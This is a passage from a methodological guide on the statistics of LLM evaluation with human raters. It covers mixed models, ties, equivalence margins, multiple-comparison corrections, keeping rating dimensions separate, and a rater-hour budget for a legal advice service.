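The talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* recommends matching the statistical model to the type of data, such as ordinal models for ordered scores and logistic regression for yes-or-no results. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for mixed models in the full NIST guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. In NIST's tests on 22 language models, mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they rest on more assumptions.

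These models can go wrong without an obvious warning. A common version includes only a general severity term for each rater, which corrects for strict and lenient raters but doesn't account for the possibility that they favor different systems. This can make a system's lead look too certain. Mandujano Reyes's first model made leads look too uncertain because it omitted a term for individual questions, which lost most of the precision gained from giving every system the same questions.

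Small samples can also make intervals too narrow. If three raters happen to agree, software may estimate the rater-by-system variance as exactly zero and report an interval as if all lawyers would agree. Researchers should publish the estimated variances so readers can spot this. They can also use a Bayesian model with a prior (a stated range of plausible values) that keeps the variance above zero. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend Bayesian methods, among others, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. They found that the usual normal intervals are often far too narrow for tests this small.

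The variance formula applies to mean scores, so planning a study around an ordinal model requires simulation. Researchers generate artificial scores with a known lead for one system, analyze them and count how often they detect the lead. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* provides code for this. The advice service could make the difference in means its main result and use the ordinal model as a check, but it should decide this before seeing the scores.

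### Ties

When a rater gives two answers the same score, the average should include that difference of zero, because dropping ties exaggerates a lead. Suppose the rival's answer scores higher in 20 of 100 comparisons, the current system's answer scores higher in 10, and the other 70 are ties. Without the ties, the rival's win rate is 67%. If each tie counts as half a win, as Yang and colleagues counted equal rubric scores, its win rate is 55%. The study should report the numbers of wins, ties and losses so that readers can calculate both rates.

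Researchers can conclude that two systems are about equally good only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between their ratings lies within a margin chosen in advance. An interval that merely includes zero is not enough. If the service considers differences under 0.15 unimportant, an interval from −0.10 to 0.12 would show that the systems are close enough, while one from −0.20 to 0.68 would leave the question open.

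### Twenty-four comparisons

Comparing four systems on four dimensions takes 24 tests, because the systems form six pairs. If all the systems were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The true risk is probably lower, because the tests share systems, raters and answers and so are not independent. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of six pairs on one measure, the risk was 19%, compared with the 26% expected from independent tests.

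The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 24 tests would need a p-value below 0.0021. The Holm method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. In the comparison of six models on multiple-choice questions, five of the 15 pairs looked significantly different before correction and three did afterwards.

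Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids most of this problem. The service can test the rival against the current system on correctness at the full 5% level, because only that result can trigger a switch. If it also wants to make claims about the other 23 comparisons, it should correct for all of them, including those that turn out uninteresting. Without a correction, it can still report them as leads for a later study.

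Mandujano Reyes also recommends an overall test of whether any of the systems differ before testing pairs. The paper's test accounts for variation among questions but not among raters, because a program marked the answers. With human scores, the overall test must also account for raters who favor different systems. In the emoji study, doing so raised the p-value from almost zero to 0.76.

### Why the four dimensions should stay separate

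An answer that gets 1 for correctness and 5 for logic, explanation and trust has the same average, 4, as an answer that gets 4 on everything. A client could lose a claim by following the first answer but would probably be fine following the second.

Averaging over many answers makes the problem even harder to see. Suppose the rival gets 5 on every dimension for 95 of 100 answers. The other five misstate a deadline and get 1 for correctness but 5 for everything else. The current system always gets 5 for correctness and averages 4.8 on the other dimensions.

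| Measure | Rival | Current system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| Average of the other three | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| Average of all four | 4.95 | 4.85 |
| Answers with a dangerous error | 5 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The rival wins on the overall average even though one in 20 of its answers could cause a client to lose a claim. Giving correctness more than half the weight would reverse the order, but readers would still see only a small gap between two high numbers. It is better to report each dimension on its own and treat dangerous errors as a separate condition. Bologna and colleagues used a rule of this kind for single-sentence ratings, failing the whole answer on correctness if one sentence was incorrect. In legal advice, that rule may be too strict for a misspelled name, but it suits a missed deadline.

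A count of zero also needs an interval. If raters find no dangerous errors in 100 answers, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 3% for the true rate, with 95% confidence. With 50 answers, the limit would be about 6%. The usual normal formula doesn't work here because it gives 0% plus or minus 0%, which would mean that the system never makes a dangerous error. If the service can't accept a risk of 3%, it has to test more questions, though raters could check the extra answers for dangerous errors only.

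### Reporting checklist

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Decision | The main comparison, the main dimension and the smallest difference that matters, with the date they were fixed |
| Questions | Source, sampling method, number and any groups of related questions |
| Systems | Version, date, settings and number of answers per question |
| Raters | Number, training, legal field, jurisdiction and any stake in the result |
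| Materials | Reference answers, accepted alternatives, and the time and sources allowed |
| Scale | Exact wording of every dimension and score |
| Assignment | Who scored which answers, in what order, and whether raters could guess the source |
| Consistency | Agreement between raters on each dimension, and each rater's agreement with their own earlier scores |
| Results | How often each system got each score, the difference in means with its interval, and wins, ties and losses |
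| Uncertainty | Whether the interval covers new questions, new raters or both, with the estimated variances |
| Multiple tests | How many comparisons the researchers made and how they corrected for them |
| Dangerous errors | The number for each system, with an upper limit |
| Missing scores | Skipped and "cannot judge" responses for each system |
| Data | Individual scores with a code for each rater, question and system |

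### A budget in rater hours

The advice service assigns each of its 100 questions to three of six raters. It allows five minutes per answer, close to the median time for rubric scoring in JudgmentBench, and has assistants look up the citations beforehand.

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 raters × 3 hours | 18 |
| Pilot | 10 questions × 4 answers × 6 raters × 5 minutes | 20 |
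| Main scoring | 100 questions × 4 answers × 3 raters × 5 minutes | 100 |
| Repeats | 5 questions × 4 answers × 6 raters × 5 minutes | 10 |
| Total for raters | | 148 |

Each rater works for about 25 hours, and preparation takes longer. Writing and checking the reference answers takes 133 hours if one specialist needs an hour to write each answer and a second needs 20 minutes to check it. Looking up two citations per answer at three minutes each adds 40 hours, which brings the total, including rating, to 321 hours.

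Costs depend heavily on who the raters are. Yang and colleagues valued the 242 hours of lawyers' time in JudgmentBench at about $48,500, using $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and $125 for those recruited through a data company. The 148 rater hours would cost roughly $30,000 at that study's average of about $200 an hour, or $18,500 at $125.

If the service has money left, it should recruit more raters before asking the same ones to score more questions. Having all six raters score every question would add 100 hours and lower the standard error from 0.124 to 0.118. Recruiting six more people and keeping three raters per question would add only 48 hours, for their training, pilot and repeats, and lower the standard error to 0.110.
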